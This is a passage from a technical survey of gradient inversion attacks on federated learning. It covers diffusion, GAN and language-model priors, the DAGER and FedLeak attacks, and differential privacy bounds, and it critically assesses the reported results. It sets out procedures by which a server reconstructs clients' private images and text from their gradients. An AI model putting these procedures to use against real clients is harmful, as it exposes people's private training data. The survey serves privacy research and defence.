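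Here too, the image that best matches the client's gradient is not always the one most like the original. Li and colleagues mapped the gradient mismatch and the LPIPS distance from the original around one of their solutions, and the two were lowest at different points. Fang and colleagues also note that a lower mismatch does not always mean a better image, although choosing the stage with the lowest mismatch worked better than always using the same stage.

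CMA-ES gave more consistent results than Adam from different random starts on ImageNet, but agreement between runs is not reliable evidence that the gradient determined the reconstruction. Runs that share a generator and a class label will resemble one another even if the gradient contributes nothing.

In a more direct check, Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, kept the correct label and ran GGL again. It still produced plausible images of the right class. Batch size, the number of local steps and how far the model had trained also made little difference to its results. For these images, the label and the generator supplied most of what a viewer would recognise. An attacker can run the same check without the original image. If random noise gives a picture as convincing as the client's gradient does, the picture from the gradient is not evidence about the client's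 data beyond the label.

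## Diffusion models, denoisers and language models as priors

A GAN turns a latent vector into an image in one pass, so an attacker can influence the result only by choosing the vector or altering the network. A diffusion model builds an image in many small steps, and an attacker can compare the unfinished image with the client's gradient at each step.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, describe two processes. The forward process adds random noise to a real image, a little at a time, until only noise is left. The reverse process uses a neural network to remove the noise step by step. If $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, the image after $t$ steps is

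$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. During training, the network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. Its prediction $\hat\epsilon$ gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

If a pixel has the value 0.6, the noise is 0.5 and $\alpha_t = 0.64$, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimate of the original pixel is (0.78 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.6. If it predicts noise of 0.4, the estimate is 0.675.

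To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, adds back slightly less noise than before, and repeats. The first estimates are blurry because many different images are consistent with such a noisy input. The attacks below use DDIM, a variant that needs fewer steps.

Attackers have used diffusion models in three ways:

- fine-tuning the model until it produces an image that matches the client's gradient;
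- leaving the model unchanged and steering each denoising step towards a better gradient match;
- running an ordinary attack and using the model to clean up its output.

### Fine-tuning the model on the client's gradient

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Diffusion Model Safe?*, start from a public pretrained model:

1. Take a picture from the model's public training set and add noise to it, stopping partway.
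2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in a few steps (at most six).
3. Run the result through the client's classifier and compute the cosine distance between its gradient and the client's.
4. Adjust the diffusion model's weights to reduce this distance, and repeat from step 2.

The attacker has to repeat the whole process for every gradient, because the model is meant to overfit to one private image. As in the second stage of GIAS, the prior acts mainly through the model's initial weights. Meng and colleagues found that the starting image did not affect the result.

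They attacked the small network of the 2019 attack, one image at a time, and compared 200 iterations of their method with 1,000 of the 2019 one:

| Dataset | Image size | 2019 attack | Fine-tuned diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 22.67 dB | 33.62 dB |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 256 × 256 | 13.18 dB | 25.27 dB |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 256 × 256 | 12.83 dB | 32.48 dB |
| ImageNet | 512 × 512 | 11.46 dB | 25.29 dB |

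The gain on large images is considerable, but this network is unusually easy to attack. Geiping and colleagues had already used the 2019 method to make near-perfect copies of CIFAR-10 images on such a network, without any prior. The SSIM scores are also implausible, since the 2019 attack's ImageNet images score 0.998 out of 1 despite a PSNR of 11.46 dB.

### Steering each denoising step

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, leave the model's weights alone. Their attack, GGSS-R, needs only one pass from noise to image. Bayes' rule gives the reason it can work. The direction that makes a noisy image more probable, given the client's gradient $g$, is the sum of two directions:

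$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t|g) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(g|x_t).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term, which makes the image more natural. The second makes it fit the gradient better, and the attacker has to approximate it, because $x_t$ is still noisy and the client's gradient came from a clean image. GGSS-R uses the current estimate $\hat{x}_0$ in place of the clean image and measures the mismatch

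$$\mathcal{L}_t = \big\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}_0(x_t), y) - g\big\|.$$

The update rule is then

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t - \sqrt{n}\,\sigma_t\,\frac{\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}_t}{\|\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}_t\|}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the mean of the model's distribution for the next image, $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the random noise normally added to each pixel value, and $n$ is the number of pixel values. When $n$ is large, the noise almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_t$. For a 256 × 256 colour image, $n$ is 196,608 and the length is about 443 times $\sigma_t$. The rule replaces the random step with one of the same length in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest, so the image keeps about the noise level that the model was trained to handle at that stage.

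The attack adds the two steps together, giving the guided step a weight of 0.2 and the random step a weight of 0.8. Because the two are almost perpendicular, about a quarter of the combined step's length is in the direction of a better match. PSNR was 41.1 dB with a guided weight of 0.2, but fell to 26.9 dB at 0.01 and to 35.6 dB at 0.8.

Using $\hat{x}_0$ introduces an error, as the earlier two-pixel example shows. The images (0.2, 0.3) and (−0.2, −0.3) both produce the gradient (0.04, 0.06). If the noisy image is equally compatible with both, the estimate is their average, (0, 0), which produces a gradient of zero. The computed mismatch is then large, even though both images match the gradient exactly.

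#### Which network the client uses matters most

Meng and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on FFHQ faces to attack single images of 256 × 256 pixels. The table gives the PSNR for faces and for the LSUN scenes, which look nothing like the model's training data:

| Client's network | CelebA faces | LSUN scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer fully connected | 43.42 dB | 38.29 dB |
| Small convolutional (two convolutions) | 41.12 dB | 25.95 dB |
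| VGG-16 | 40.76 dB | 22.79 dB |
| ResNet-18 | 10.79 dB | 9.99 dB |

An attack on the fully connected network needs no prior, because dividing its first-layer gradients gives a single image exactly. The small convolutional network and VGG-16 pass the features at each position into a large fully connected layer, so one image's gradient reveals those features too. ResNet-18 averages each channel over all positions before its fully connected layer, and an attack on it with a face prior recovered almost nothing of the photographs of faces it targeted.

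Meng and colleagues say that the attack needs no knowledge of the client's data, since it also worked on scenes. But on the small convolutional network it did 15 dB worse on scenes than on faces, so the match between prior and data probably still matters. (They tested ImageNet as well, but the PSNR and squared errors in those results contradict each other.)

The attack also depends on having one image per gradient. On the small convolutional network, PSNR fell from 41.1 dB for one face to 24.5 dB for two, 17.5 dB for four and 12.1 dB for eight. For large batches, *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* pursues the easier goal of recovering images representative of a user's data instead of every image in the batch.

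#### Comparisons with earlier attacks

The 2025 paper reports that GGSS-R beats GIFD by about 21 dB on faces, but the comparison is unreliable. Its scores for GIFD and for Geiping and colleagues' attack are those Fang and colleagues published for 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet images. Meng and colleagues' 2024 paper lists the same numbers under ImageNet, and both papers appear to have swapped the scores of GGL and GIAS. The 21 dB gap is therefore between attacks on different images, of different sizes and probably on different networks.

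The same problem affects the result with noise, the paper's main subject. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 on the gradient, GGSS-R reached 14.98 dB, and the table gives 13.90 dB for GGL and 13.71 dB for GIFD. Fang and colleagues had reported the same GIFD score on faces with this noise, but 14.90 dB for GGL. If the table's GGL score is 1 dB too low by mistake, GGSS-R's lead over GGL is less than 0.1 dB.

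### Cleaning up the output of another attack

*GUIDE* uses a diffusion model after the attack instead of inside it. Attacks on large batches usually return distorted versions of the client's images, and the distortions follow patterns that a network can learn to remove. The server prepares its denoiser in advance:

1. Collect images that resemble the client's (the surrogate dataset).
2. Compute the update that a client with these images would send.
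3. Run the attack on that update, and save each distorted result with its original.
4. Train the denoiser to turn the distorted images into the originals.

The server then attacks the real client and passes the results through the denoiser. The denoiser has learned to undo the damage done by one particular attack, whereas an ordinary diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise.

GUIDE's first test added a denoiser to Kariyappa and colleagues' attack on a VGG-16, with ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels and FedSGD. Training used about 85,000 pairs of images. The final denoiser blends the output of a diffusion model (65%) with that of a convolutional network (35%). At a batch size of 256, the results were:

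| Measure | Attack alone | With GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is closer) | 12.35 dB | 14.78 dB |
| SSIM (higher is closer) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| DreamSim (lower is closer) | 0.60 | 0.44 |

DreamSim uses networks tuned on human judgements to compare images by features such as pose and object shape. LPIPS got worse at every batch size while DreamSim got better, and the paper argues from its pictures that LPIPS is the wrong measure here. That may be true, since Sun and colleagues also found that LPIPS often differs from human judgements. However, a denoiser could improve the DreamSim score by drawing a plausible object from a vague shape, whether or not the details are right. The 2.4 dB gain in PSNR is better evidence of accuracy, though at 14.78 dB the reconstructions are still rough.

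Denoising also saves time. After 4,000 of the attack's 25,000 iterations, the denoised images already had a better DreamSim score (0.55) than the images from the full attack without a denoiser.

The second test used 128 × 128-pixel face images, a ResNet-18 and FedAvg, with 16 images and five local epochs. The underlying attack, ROG, recovers 32 × 32-pixel images and then enlarges them. Replacing its general-purpose enlarger with GUIDE's denoiser raised PSNR from 17.78 to 19.50 dB and lowered DreamSim from 0.56 to 0.30, a 46% improvement. The small image has 3,072 values and the large one 49,152, so most of the fine detail in these faces must come from the denoiser. The paper suggests that some of the faces may be recognisable, but it does not test this with a face-recognition system or with people.

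The surrogate images were faces of other people from the same collection. When the client's faces came from a different collection, FFHQ, the improvement in DreamSim shrank to 32%.

When clients jointly train a diffusion model, the server already holds a model that may match their data well. *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models (2024)* uses this trained model to constrain the search for the clients' images.

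### Noisy gradients and differential privacy

Denoisers seem well suited to defeating clients who add noise to their gradients, and several of these papers describe such noise as differential privacy. Adding noise is only part of what that term requires. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

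$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a tiny $\delta$, including a particular photograph makes any update the client sends at most about 2.7 times more likely, apart from a very small probability of failure. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is about 3,000. Researchers usually regard an $\varepsilon$ near 1 as strong protection and values up to about 10 as still useful.

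To get this guarantee, a client first clips each image's gradient to a maximum length $C$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry. Without clipping, one unusual image could change the gradient by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide it. The guarantee depends on the ratio $\sigma/C$. For one update from one image, with $\delta$ = 0.00001, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives:

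| $\sigma/C$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| 3.7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 92 |
| 0.01 | about 5,400 |

Averaging over a batch improves the guarantee because each image then has a smaller effect on the update. Sending updates in many rounds weakens the guarantee.

Neither of Meng and colleagues' papers clips the gradients, so their noise gives no guarantee at all. It is still possible to ask what $\varepsilon$ would be if the client had clipped to length 1. These are GGSS-R's results on faces with the small convolutional network:

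| Noise variance | Standard deviation | PSNR | $\varepsilon$ if $C = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 28.0 dB | about 5,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 24.1 dB | about 630 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 15.0 dB | 92 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9.0 dB | 18 |

The attack works well only when the privacy guarantee is too weak to be meaningful. It recovers nothing at an $\varepsilon$ of 18, which is still a weaker guarantee than most people would accept.

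These scores also favour the attacker. GGSS-R's reconstruction first approaches the true image and then drifts towards one that fits the noise. The table uses the best step, which Meng and colleagues find by comparing each step with the original image. A real attacker cannot do this.

GUIDE's gains disappeared sooner as noise increased. With batches of eight and noise of 0.0001, it raised PSNR from 12.11 to 13.25 dB. At 0.001, the underlying attack recovered so little of the images that the denoiser made PSNR slightly worse. The paper describes this noise as differentially private but does not state an $\varepsilon$. GUIDE did much better against compression. When the client sent only the largest 5% of gradient entries, a denoiser retrained for this defence lowered DreamSim from 0.59 to 0.30, which was as good as its score without the defence.

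When a single client adds enough noise for a useful privacy guarantee, the noise is far larger than its gradient. A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so noise with $\sigma/C = 0.6$ is roughly 2,000 times as long as the clipped gradient. The shared model can learn from such updates only if the server averages a great many of them. Many systems therefore let the server add the noise after averaging. This protects people's data from anyone who later obtains the model, but not from the server, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

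### When the client sends only LoRA gradients

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a pretrained model and trains pairs of small matrices whose products it adds to the original weights. ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, has weight matrices of 384 × 384, or 147,456 numbers. A rank-16 LoRA update has only 12,288 numbers for each of these matrices. Because the update contains less information, the attack has to rely more on the prior.

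*Breaking the Privacy Promise* tests a GAN prior rather than a diffusion model. On single CIFAR-10 images, GIAS with this generator averaged 15.77 dB, while GradViT, which has no generator, averaged 15.03 dB. GIAS's scores varied by about 4.5 dB, so this difference is weak evidence that the generator helps.

The reconstructions often contained the right patches in the wrong places. A vision transformer marks each patch's place by adding a vector called a positional embedding. LoRA normally freezes these vectors, so the client sends no gradient for them. In the study's attack, the server specifies a model with extra trainable positional embeddings in the later layers. Their gradients contain a separate entry for each position, so the attacker can work out where each patch belongs.

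This change raised GIAS from 15.77 to 25.91 dB but GradViT only from 15.03 to 16.62 dB. On celebrity faces of 128 × 128 pixels, GIAS rose from 11.71 to 19.54 dB. A good generator and the positional information therefore work much better together than either alone. The gain was large for a batch of four (12.10 to 20.97 dB) but small for batches of 16 and 32. When clients trained on 16 images for several steps, GIAS reached only about 13 dB with the extra embeddings, slightly below GradViT without them.

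The study calls its server honest-but-curious because the server discloses the new architecture, which also improves accuracy. The server would not qualify under Geiping and colleagues' definition, although a client would have little reason to object to the new architecture.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 stopped the attack, cutting SSIM from 0.79 to 0.03. The study also combined noise with clipping to length 4, but it added the noise before clipping, which gives no differential privacy guarantee. Clipping first with the same settings would still give an $\varepsilon$ of about 970 for one image.

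### Language models as priors for text

Text needs a different kind of prior because it consists of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. A language model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. An attacker can adjust these vectors as if they were pixels, but each one must end up matching the embedding of a real token. Token order is also hard to recover, since the same tokens in a different order can produce almost the same gradient.

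Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, use a second language model, GPT-2, to judge which order reads most naturally. GPT-2 gives the probability of each token given those before it, and the attack averages the negative logarithms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Fluent text has a low score. The search alternates between adjusting the word vectors and reordering the tokens:

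1. Start from random vectors, keeping the best of 500 attempts and then the best of 500 random orders.
2. Adjust the vectors for 75 steps to match the client's gradient. A penalty keeps their average length close to that of real embeddings, because they otherwise grow steadily.
3. Try 200 rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens, moving one token or a run of tokens, or moving the start of the sentence to the end.
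4. Accept a rearrangement if it lowers the gradient mismatch plus a weighted $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally replace each vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary.

Suppose "nice weather is." has a gradient mismatch of 0.205 and a GPT-2 score of 7, while "weather is nice." has 0.210 and 4. With a weight of 0.01 on the GPT-2 score, the totals are 0.275 and 0.25, so the attack selects the natural word order even though its gradient match is slightly worse.

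Balunović and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model that clients were training to classify sentences, and assumed that the attacker knew each sentence's label and length. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the attack recovers, and ROUGE-2, which does the same for pairs of adjacent words. For single sentences of typically five to nine words, the results were:

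| Version of the attack | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 89.6 | 51.9 |
| Reordering without GPT-2 | 86.7 | 26.6 |
| No reordering | 86.6 | 29.6 |

Most of the recovered words come from the gradient, and much of their order comes from GPT-2. Reordering without GPT-2 was slightly worse than not reordering at all. The prior helped less on film reviews of 14 to 27 words, where ROUGE-2 was 16.3 with GPT-2 and 9.9 without. One review contained the phrase "lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship", which the attack returned as "lovely depiction mysteries of mysteries of friendship".

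A fluency prior can also mislead. The short sentences came from a dataset for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and GPT-2 favours a grammatical version even when the original is ungrammatical.

#### What has replaced LAMP

Later attacks dropped the language model. *DAGER (2024)* checks directly whether a given token was in the client's text. A transformer layer multiplies the matrix $Z$, which has one row per token, by weights $W_Q$ to get $Q = ZW_Q$. The gradient for these weights is

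$$\nabla_{W_Q}\mathcal{L} = Z^\top\,\nabla_{Q}\mathcal{L},$$

so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the client's token vectors. If the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries, the columns normally span a subspace that contains every token the client used and almost certainly no others.

For example, suppose the vectors have three entries and the client's two tokens have the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The gradient's columns then lie in the plane through these two vectors and the origin. The vector (1, 1, 0) lies 1.15 away from this plane, so the client did not use the token it represents.

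DAGER tests every token in the vocabulary at every position. It then builds sentences one token at a time, keeping those that pass the same test in the second layer. Each vector there also depends on the preceding tokens, so the attack can recover the order from the gradient itself. On GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and BERT, it recovered batches of up to 128 sequences with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 above 0.99 out of 1. The fixed vocabulary serves the same purpose as a prior for images, since it limits the attacker's search to a finite list of candidates.

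The limit applies to the total number of tokens in the batch. In the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, a batch of 128 sentences reaches the limit at six tokens per sentence. *SOMP (2026)* notes that DAGER becomes unstable near this point and that its exhaustive search takes a lot of computation.

Noise also makes the check fail, because it pushes the gradient's columns out of the subspace. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns to adjusting vectors continuously, but minimises each vector's distance from the subspace instead of matching the whole gradient. Under noise that reduced DAGER's scores to almost zero, TIGER kept a ROUGE-1 above 70% up to a noise standard deviation of 0.001. On encoder models, in which every token depends on the whole sentence, it reached 60% for batches of 16.

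Kalikman and colleagues describe these as the first successful reconstructions under differential privacy. However, for a single example clipped to length 1, noise of 0.001 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 500,000. Stronger noise soon harms the model. In LAMP's tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered the classifier's score from 0.557 to 0.364 (1 is perfect), and the attack still recovered about 70% of the words.

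## How much comes from the prior and how much from the gradient

A prior helps only a server that can obtain it. Du and colleagues rank what attackers assume on six levels, by how easily a server in a working system could get it:

- Level 0, basic information: the model, the gradient, the dimensions of the data and the number of samples.
- Level 1, simple priors: general regularities, such as the smoothness of photographs.
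- Level 2, data distribution: what the client's data look like, which an attacker needs to train a suitable generator.
- Level 3, training details: the client's learning rate, mini-batch size, epochs and optimiser.
- Level 4, BN statistics: the means and variances of the client's own batch.
- Level 5, malicious behaviour: changing the model or the protocol.

Du and colleagues consider levels 0 and 1 easy to reach, levels 2 to 4 strong assumptions, and level 5 unrealistic because clients can notice it. The table places each kind of prior on this scale. They assigned the levels for smoothness, generators and batch statistics, and the others follow from what each method needs.

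| Prior | Level | What the attacker needs | Who supplies it | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0, or 2 with example images | The last layer's gradient, and often labelled example images if the model is trained | The client, by sending the gradient | Every round, but most accurate early in training |
| Smoothness and pixel range | 1 | To know that the data are photographs | Nobody | Always |
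| Running BN statistics | 0 | A model with BN layers | The server already has them | Every round, but they describe earlier data |
| Statistics from another network | 2 | A network trained on similar images | Public model collections | When the server can guess the kind of data |
| Generative model | 2 | A generator trained on similar images | Public datasets | When the server can guess the kind of data |
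| Exact batch statistics | 4 | The batch's means and variances | The client | When the client sends them, or sends running statistics after one local step |

Levels 3 and 5 concern the training procedure rather than the data, so they have no row. Level 3 still matters because an attacker needs those details to simulate several local steps. Du and colleagues say a server usually lacks them, while *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* says a server knows the learning rate and batch size under the basic protocol. A server that sets the training configuration certainly knows them. Level 4 can be easier to reach than level 2. For example, if a hospital returns its running statistics after one step, the server can undo the moving average, but a generator for rare scans may not exist.

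### Starting the attack near the answer

When an attack with a strong prior returns a good picture, the picture alone does not show how much of it the gradient determined. Valadi and colleagues separated the two by giving the attacker a prior of known strength, namely the client's own image mixed with noise. If $x^*$ is the true image and $x_0$ is random noise, the attack starts from

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$$

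and runs until it stops improving. At $\alpha = 0$ the attacker has only noise, and at $\alpha = 1$ the attacker already has the answer. If the gradient determines the image and the search works, the attack should reach it from any start. If not, the result should be about as good as the start.

Valadi and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with five modern image classifiers. These models were designed for ImageNet, and their first layers shrink images so sharply that little of a 32 × 32 picture would survive, so the researchers changed those layers to shrink images less. Two transformers, Swin-T and SwinV2-T, gave accurate reconstructions from every starting image. For ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the reconstructions got worse as the starting image became noisier. MaxViT-T's LPIPS, for example, rose from 0.014 to 0.131. The results for these three models were still cleaner than their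 noisy starting images, but the TV penalty probably accounts for much of that.

In the two-pixel example, the starting point can decide which input the search finds. The true input is (0.2, 0.3), but (−0.2, −0.3) produces the same gradient, so both match it perfectly. Suppose the noise is (−0.5, −0.1). With $\alpha = 0.7$, the search starts at (−0.01, 0.18) and ends at the true input. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it starts at (−0.15, 0.1) and ends at (−0.2, −0.3).

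Valadi and colleagues describe the test as an upper bound on what a prior can contribute, because no realistic prior contains the client's actual pixels. That is reasonable for a prior that only supplies a starting point, but a generator or a BN term keeps excluding images throughout the search and could contribute more. In the example, the rule that pixels are never negative rules out the false answer from every starting point, although it gives far less information about this client than a half-noisy copy of the image does. The same may be true of ViT-B/16. Its results in this test depended on the starting point, yet GradViT recovered detailed ImageNet photographs from the gradients of a ViT-B/16 with the help of another network's BN statistics. This suggests that the gradient holds information that plain matching fails to extract.

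### Testing whether the gradient points the right way

When an attack fails, it is unclear whether the gradient lacked the information or the optimiser failed to find the image. Valadi and colleagues therefore built a test that needs less computation, called a feasibility probe. The probe moves along the path from noise to the true image and checks at each point whether the matching distance favours a step towards that image.

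A falling gradient distance is not enough evidence that a reconstruction is approaching the true input. In the two-pixel example, the squared distance at the starting noise (−0.5, −0.1) is 0.0442. A step one-tenth of the way to the true input lowers it to 0.0222, but a step of the same length that only raises the first pixel lowers it further, to 0.0188. An optimiser would take the second step, and from this start it ends at the false answer.

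The probe makes this comparison with random steps. Let $J$ be the matching distance, $\delta$ the step towards the true image and $u_k$ a random direction of length 1. The two improvements are

$$\Delta^* = J(x) - J(x+\delta), \qquad \Delta_k = J(x) - J(x+\|\delta\|\,u_k).$$

The probe tries ten random directions at each point. If any $\Delta_k$ is larger than $\Delta^*$, the point counts as non-specific. The non-specificity rate is the share of such points between $\alpha = 0$ and 0.9, averaged over ten noise starts. A rate of 0 means no random step beat the true one, and a rate near 1 means the distance gives an optimiser almost no guidance. The random directions are smooth patterns, because pixel-by-pixel noise rarely lowers the distance in a large image and would be too easy to beat. The probe omits the TV penalty.

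The probe takes about 4,000 passes through the model, roughly a tenth of the computation needed for one attack. Valadi and colleagues ran it on the five classifiers and on three object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a scene. The detectors processed photographs from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes.

| Model | Non-specificity rate | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.00 | succeeded |
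| SwinV2-T | 0.05 | succeeded |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | failed |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.09 | failed |
| MaxViT-T | 0.76 | failed |
| YOLOv8-nano, inference mode | 0.00 | faint but visible structure |
| YOLOv8-nano, training mode | 0.97 | failed |
| RetinaNet, inference mode | 0.68 | failed |
| RetinaNet, training mode | 0.88 | failed |
| DETR, either mode | 0.91 | failed |

The attack failed whenever the rate was high, but it also failed on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, where the rate was low. For those two, Valadi and colleagues suspect that many images fit the gradient about equally well. The probe also shows differences between cases where the attack fails. RetinaNet in inference mode resisted the attack, but its distance favoured the true image over the last 30% of the path, so an attacker with a very good starting point might succeed. Du and colleagues' measure of vulnerability, which records how much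 the gradient changes when the true image is altered slightly, covers only the area around that image.

At 224 × 224 pixels, the probe gives every model a rate of 0, even those that resist the attack, because the random directions are too weak to compete. It is therefore not useful for assessing ImageNet classifiers at full resolution, which are closer to what a company would deploy.

### One image, modern models

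For full-size ImageNet photographs, Valadi and colleagues had to rely on complete attacks. They gave the attacker a single image, its label and a model without dropout (the random switching-off of features during training). They picked the most vulnerable of five photographs and attacked each model 30 times with tuned settings. The attack on Swin-T gave a partial reconstruction with an SSIM of 0.387. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T scored almost as high, 0.343 and 0.338, but their reconstructions showed only traces of colour and no object. Attacks on MaxViT-T (0.214) and ViT-B/16 (0.017) produced little but noise. With two images instead of one, even Swin-T's score fell to 0.108 and the partial reconstruction was lost.

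SwinV2-T leaked everything in the CIFAR-10 test and almost nothing here. The two versions of the model differ in their first layers and in image size, so a vulnerable small version is poor evidence that the full-size one is vulnerable too.

The attack failed on all three detectors when clients trained in training mode, again with one image. At 36% to 52% of the points on the path, depending on the detector, a step towards the true image made the match worse. YOLOv8-nano leaked only in inference mode, which is not how people train it, and the test used random weights. Even then, the matching distance changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the path. The attack worked only after Valadi and colleagues doubled the numerical precision. At ordinary precision it returned a blank image, which would have led an auditor to declare the model safe.

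Valadi and colleagues excluded generators and borrowed statistics such as GradViT's, so these failures may not carry over to attackers with learned priors. They also tested only one target image per setting, and chose the ImageNet image because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. They warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they were able to attack.

Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops the federated learning framework FEDn, so they have a commercial interest in federated learning looking safe. The team partly offset this by strengthening the attack before reporting its failures and by publishing the attack code.

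### Local steps, training stage and compressed updates

Du and colleagues and Guo and colleagues reach similarly sceptical conclusions by making the client behave more normally. Du and colleagues let a client with four CIFAR-10 images take several training steps on the same batch before sending its update. They compared a pixel attack that uses TV with a latent search in a pretrained GAN, and they regard an image as unrecognisable once its LPIPS passes 0.1:

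| Local steps | Pixels with TV | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 |

After one step, the pixel attack's reconstruction was much closer to the original than the GAN's. After eight steps the GAN's was closer, though both attacks had failed by Du and colleagues' standard. The GAN's reconstruction worsens less with more steps because less of it comes from the gradient.

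Their proof that extra steps cause extra error assumes a server that treats the whole update as one gradient. A server can instead simulate the client's steps, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In Guo and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, with five local epochs and mini-batches of 16, a server that knew the training details reached 14.85 dB and one that did not simulate the steps reached 11.03 dB. Du and colleagues found almost no benefit. After ten mini-batches, LPIPS was 0.143 with the details and 0.145 without them.

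Attacks also weaken as the model learns. Du and colleagues trained nine common classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked each one in every round. For VGG-11, PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about the fifteenth round. Guo and colleagues explain that a trained model produces similar gradients for different images, so gradient matching cannot distinguish them. Repeated labels in a batch cause the same problem, even when the attacker knows the labels. In batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the PSNR of Guo and colleagues' reconstructions fell from 22.03 dB with no shared labels to 14.03 dB when all four images had the same label. The gradient of one image from a same-label batch had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the gradient of the whole batch.

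Finally, many systems compress updates to save bandwidth. Du and colleagues found that rounding each gradient entry to two bits stopped their attacks on a ResNet-18 while reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 5%. Clipping barely affected the attacks, even at settings that damaged the model. But their general claim that simple processing is enough depends on a lenient standard, since they count an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable.

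### Attacks that match the gradient better

*Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* disputes the idea that the gradient contains too little information to reconstruct the image. It tests a single image on a fully connected network. The failed reconstructions had gradients 0.15 to 0.2 away from the client's gradient, while the true image stayed below 0.1 even with visible noise added. The failed reconstructions were therefore not alternative images that fit the gradient equally well. Restarting the search or temporarily enlarging its steps barely helped, so local minima are an unlikely cause of the failures. More likely, the range of safe step sizes was very small and kept changing, so ordinary optimisers could not solve the matching problem.

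On GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, Du and colleagues got an LPIPS of 0.205 (lower is better) when they matched the full gradient. They got 0.088 when they matched only the gradient of one early block, which holds 2.27% of the weights. The full gradient includes the block's gradient, so the worse result must come from a harder search.

The attack in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, called FedLeak, uses the same insight. It matches only the half of the entries with the largest values in the guess's own gradient. It also checks the slope a little further along before each step, which shortens steps that would overshoot. A TV penalty and a penalty on active features complete the objective. On batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, the parts contributed very unequally:

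| Change to the attack | PSNR before | PSNR after |
|---|---|---|
| Match half of the entries instead of all | 15.06 dB | 21.33 dB |
| Add TV at its best weight | 21.05 dB | 21.99 dB |
| Add the penalty on active features at its best weight | 20.84 dB | 21.80 dB |

Inferring the labels first added another 1.1 dB on ImageNet batches of 32 and 2 dB on batches of 128. By this measure, better matching added several times as much as any of the priors.

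To approximate realistic conditions, the FedLeak evaluation uses settings based on a survey of published applications, with batches of 16 to 64, pretrained weights, high-resolution medical images and either one local step or one full epoch. The server receives no BN statistics. With batches of 16, FedLeak reached 20.07 dB on ImageNet and 18.40 dB on microscope images of lung and colon tissue. The tissue score fell to 13.55 dB when the client trained for one epoch (12 steps on different batches). Three volunteers still judged that 20.4% of those reconstructions strongly resembled the originals, compared with 0.35% for ROG, an earlier attack. Tissue slides of the same type look alike, so resemblance is weaker evidence than identifying the original slide.

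Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, also improved the matching. (They are a different group from the one behind the 2019 attack.) They noticed that some ways of choosing a network's initial weights leave more zeros in the gradient, and that attacks do worse when there are more zeros. Their attack works in two stages:

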